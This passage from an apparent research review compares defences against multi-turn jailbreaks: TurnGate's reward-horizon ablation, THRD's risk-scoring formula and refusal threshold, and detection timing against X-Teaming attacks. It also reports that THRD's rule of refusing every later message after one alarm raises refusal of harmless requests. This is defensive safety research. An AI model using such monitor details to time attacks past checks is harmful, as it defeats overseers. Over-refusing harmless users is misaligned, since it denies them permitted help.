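TurnGate's reinforcement learning rewards the monitor for letting replies through before $t^*$ and for blocking at $t^*$. It penalises early blocks, missed attacks and any block in a harmless conversation. In the original method, the training signal for each decision is the sum of that decision's reward and the rewards at all later turns. In a five-turn dialogue, the signal for the first decision therefore includes the rewards from all five turns.

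*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* tested whether those later rewards are necessary. Wei, Lee and Erichson retrained TurnGate with a limit of $K$ later rewards, so that the signal for turn $i$ was

$$A_i^{(K)} = \sum_{j=i}^{\min(i+K,\,T)} r_j.$$

With $K=0$, the monitor learns each decision only from the reward at that turn. All versions started from the same partly trained monitor and used the same recorded dialogues.

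The monitor blocks when its score for a turn exceeds a threshold, originally 0.5. At that threshold, versions trained with more later rewards generally did better. But the versions scored turns on different scales, so the researchers chose the best threshold for each one on separate validation data. With these thresholds, the version with $K=0$ had an F1 score of 0.661, and the version with all later rewards had 0.664. The two were also nearly equal on a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. The chance of ranking a harm-enabling turn above one that wasn't was 81.0% with $K=0$ and 80.9% with all later rewards.

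The researchers trained each version with only one random seed, so these small differences may not be meaningful. Their reproduction of the original method scored 0.644 at the original threshold, compared with the 0.699 that Shen and colleagues had published, and that gap is much larger than any difference between the calibrated versions. The experiment supports the claim that later rewards made little difference here, but it can't establish which version is best.

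The monitor with $K=0$ still reads the whole dialogue before every decision, in training and in use. $K$ limits only which rewards influence each decision, so the result doesn't mean that a defence can ignore the early part of a conversation. The effective horizon is measured by deleting early messages, and this experiment deleted none.

A reward at one turn also contains information about the rest of the dialogue. To decide whether passing the second reply was right, someone must know that the conversation became harmful at, say, the fourth turn and not the second. The researchers already had those labels, so each decision had its own correct answer, which probably explains why later rewards added so little. Without such labels, a training method might have only the final outcome to learn from and would need some way to assign credit to earlier turns.

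The use of recorded dialogues may also matter, because in a live conversation an early intervention can change what the attacker does next. Later rewards might be more useful in training that includes those reactions.

### How early defences detect attacks

A defence that reads only the opening message will miss many attacks. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, recorded when their defence first refused during attacks by X-Teaming that could last up to seven turns. These are the shares of the attacks it caught:

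| First refusal | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 18.0% | 29.1% |
| Turn 2 | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| Turn 3 or later | 26.2% | 9.1% |

On both models, the defence caught more than 70% of these attacks only at the second turn or later. *HRGuard* (2026), a defence against the manipulation of relationships in conversations with AI agents, also found that the second turn dominated for most of the models that generated its conversations. One reason may be that first messages more often look safe. In He and colleagues' data on successful attacks against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a safety classifier rated 78% of first messages as safe, but only 51% of second messages.

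The design of THRD also contributes to this pattern. It requires no training and gives each user message a risk score $R_i$ from 1 to 5. It then adds a penalty $\Omega_{i-1}$ if it found signs of harm in the conversation or in the target model's reply at the previous turn:

$$F_i = R_i + \left(1 - \frac{R_i-1}{4}\right)\Omega_{i-1}.$$

The defence refuses when the total exceeds 3.5. No turn precedes the opening message, so the defence can refuse it only if it scores above 3.5 by itself. At the second turn, the earlier message can push the total above 3.5 even if the new one scores only 3. Another defence might detect the same attacks earlier or later, so the 70% depends on the defence as well as the attacks.

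Ma and colleagues also didn't mark the first harm-enabling turn, so a refusal at turn 2 might have been on time or, by TurnGate's standard, several turns too early.

A mistaken early refusal is a serious problem in THRD because the defence then refuses every later message in the conversation. This rule makes the defence stronger. Without it, X-Teaming's success rate on Llama-3-8B rose from 1.59% to 5.15%. But an innocent user who triggers one false alarm can't continue. On XSTest, a set of single harmless requests that look dangerous, THRD raised the refusal rate from 9.6% to 12.4% for the Qwen model and from 16.0% to 18.8% for the Llama model. Longer conversations give a defence more chances to make a mistake. If each harmless message had an independent 2% chance of triggering a refusal, about 18% of ten-message conversations would end in refusal.
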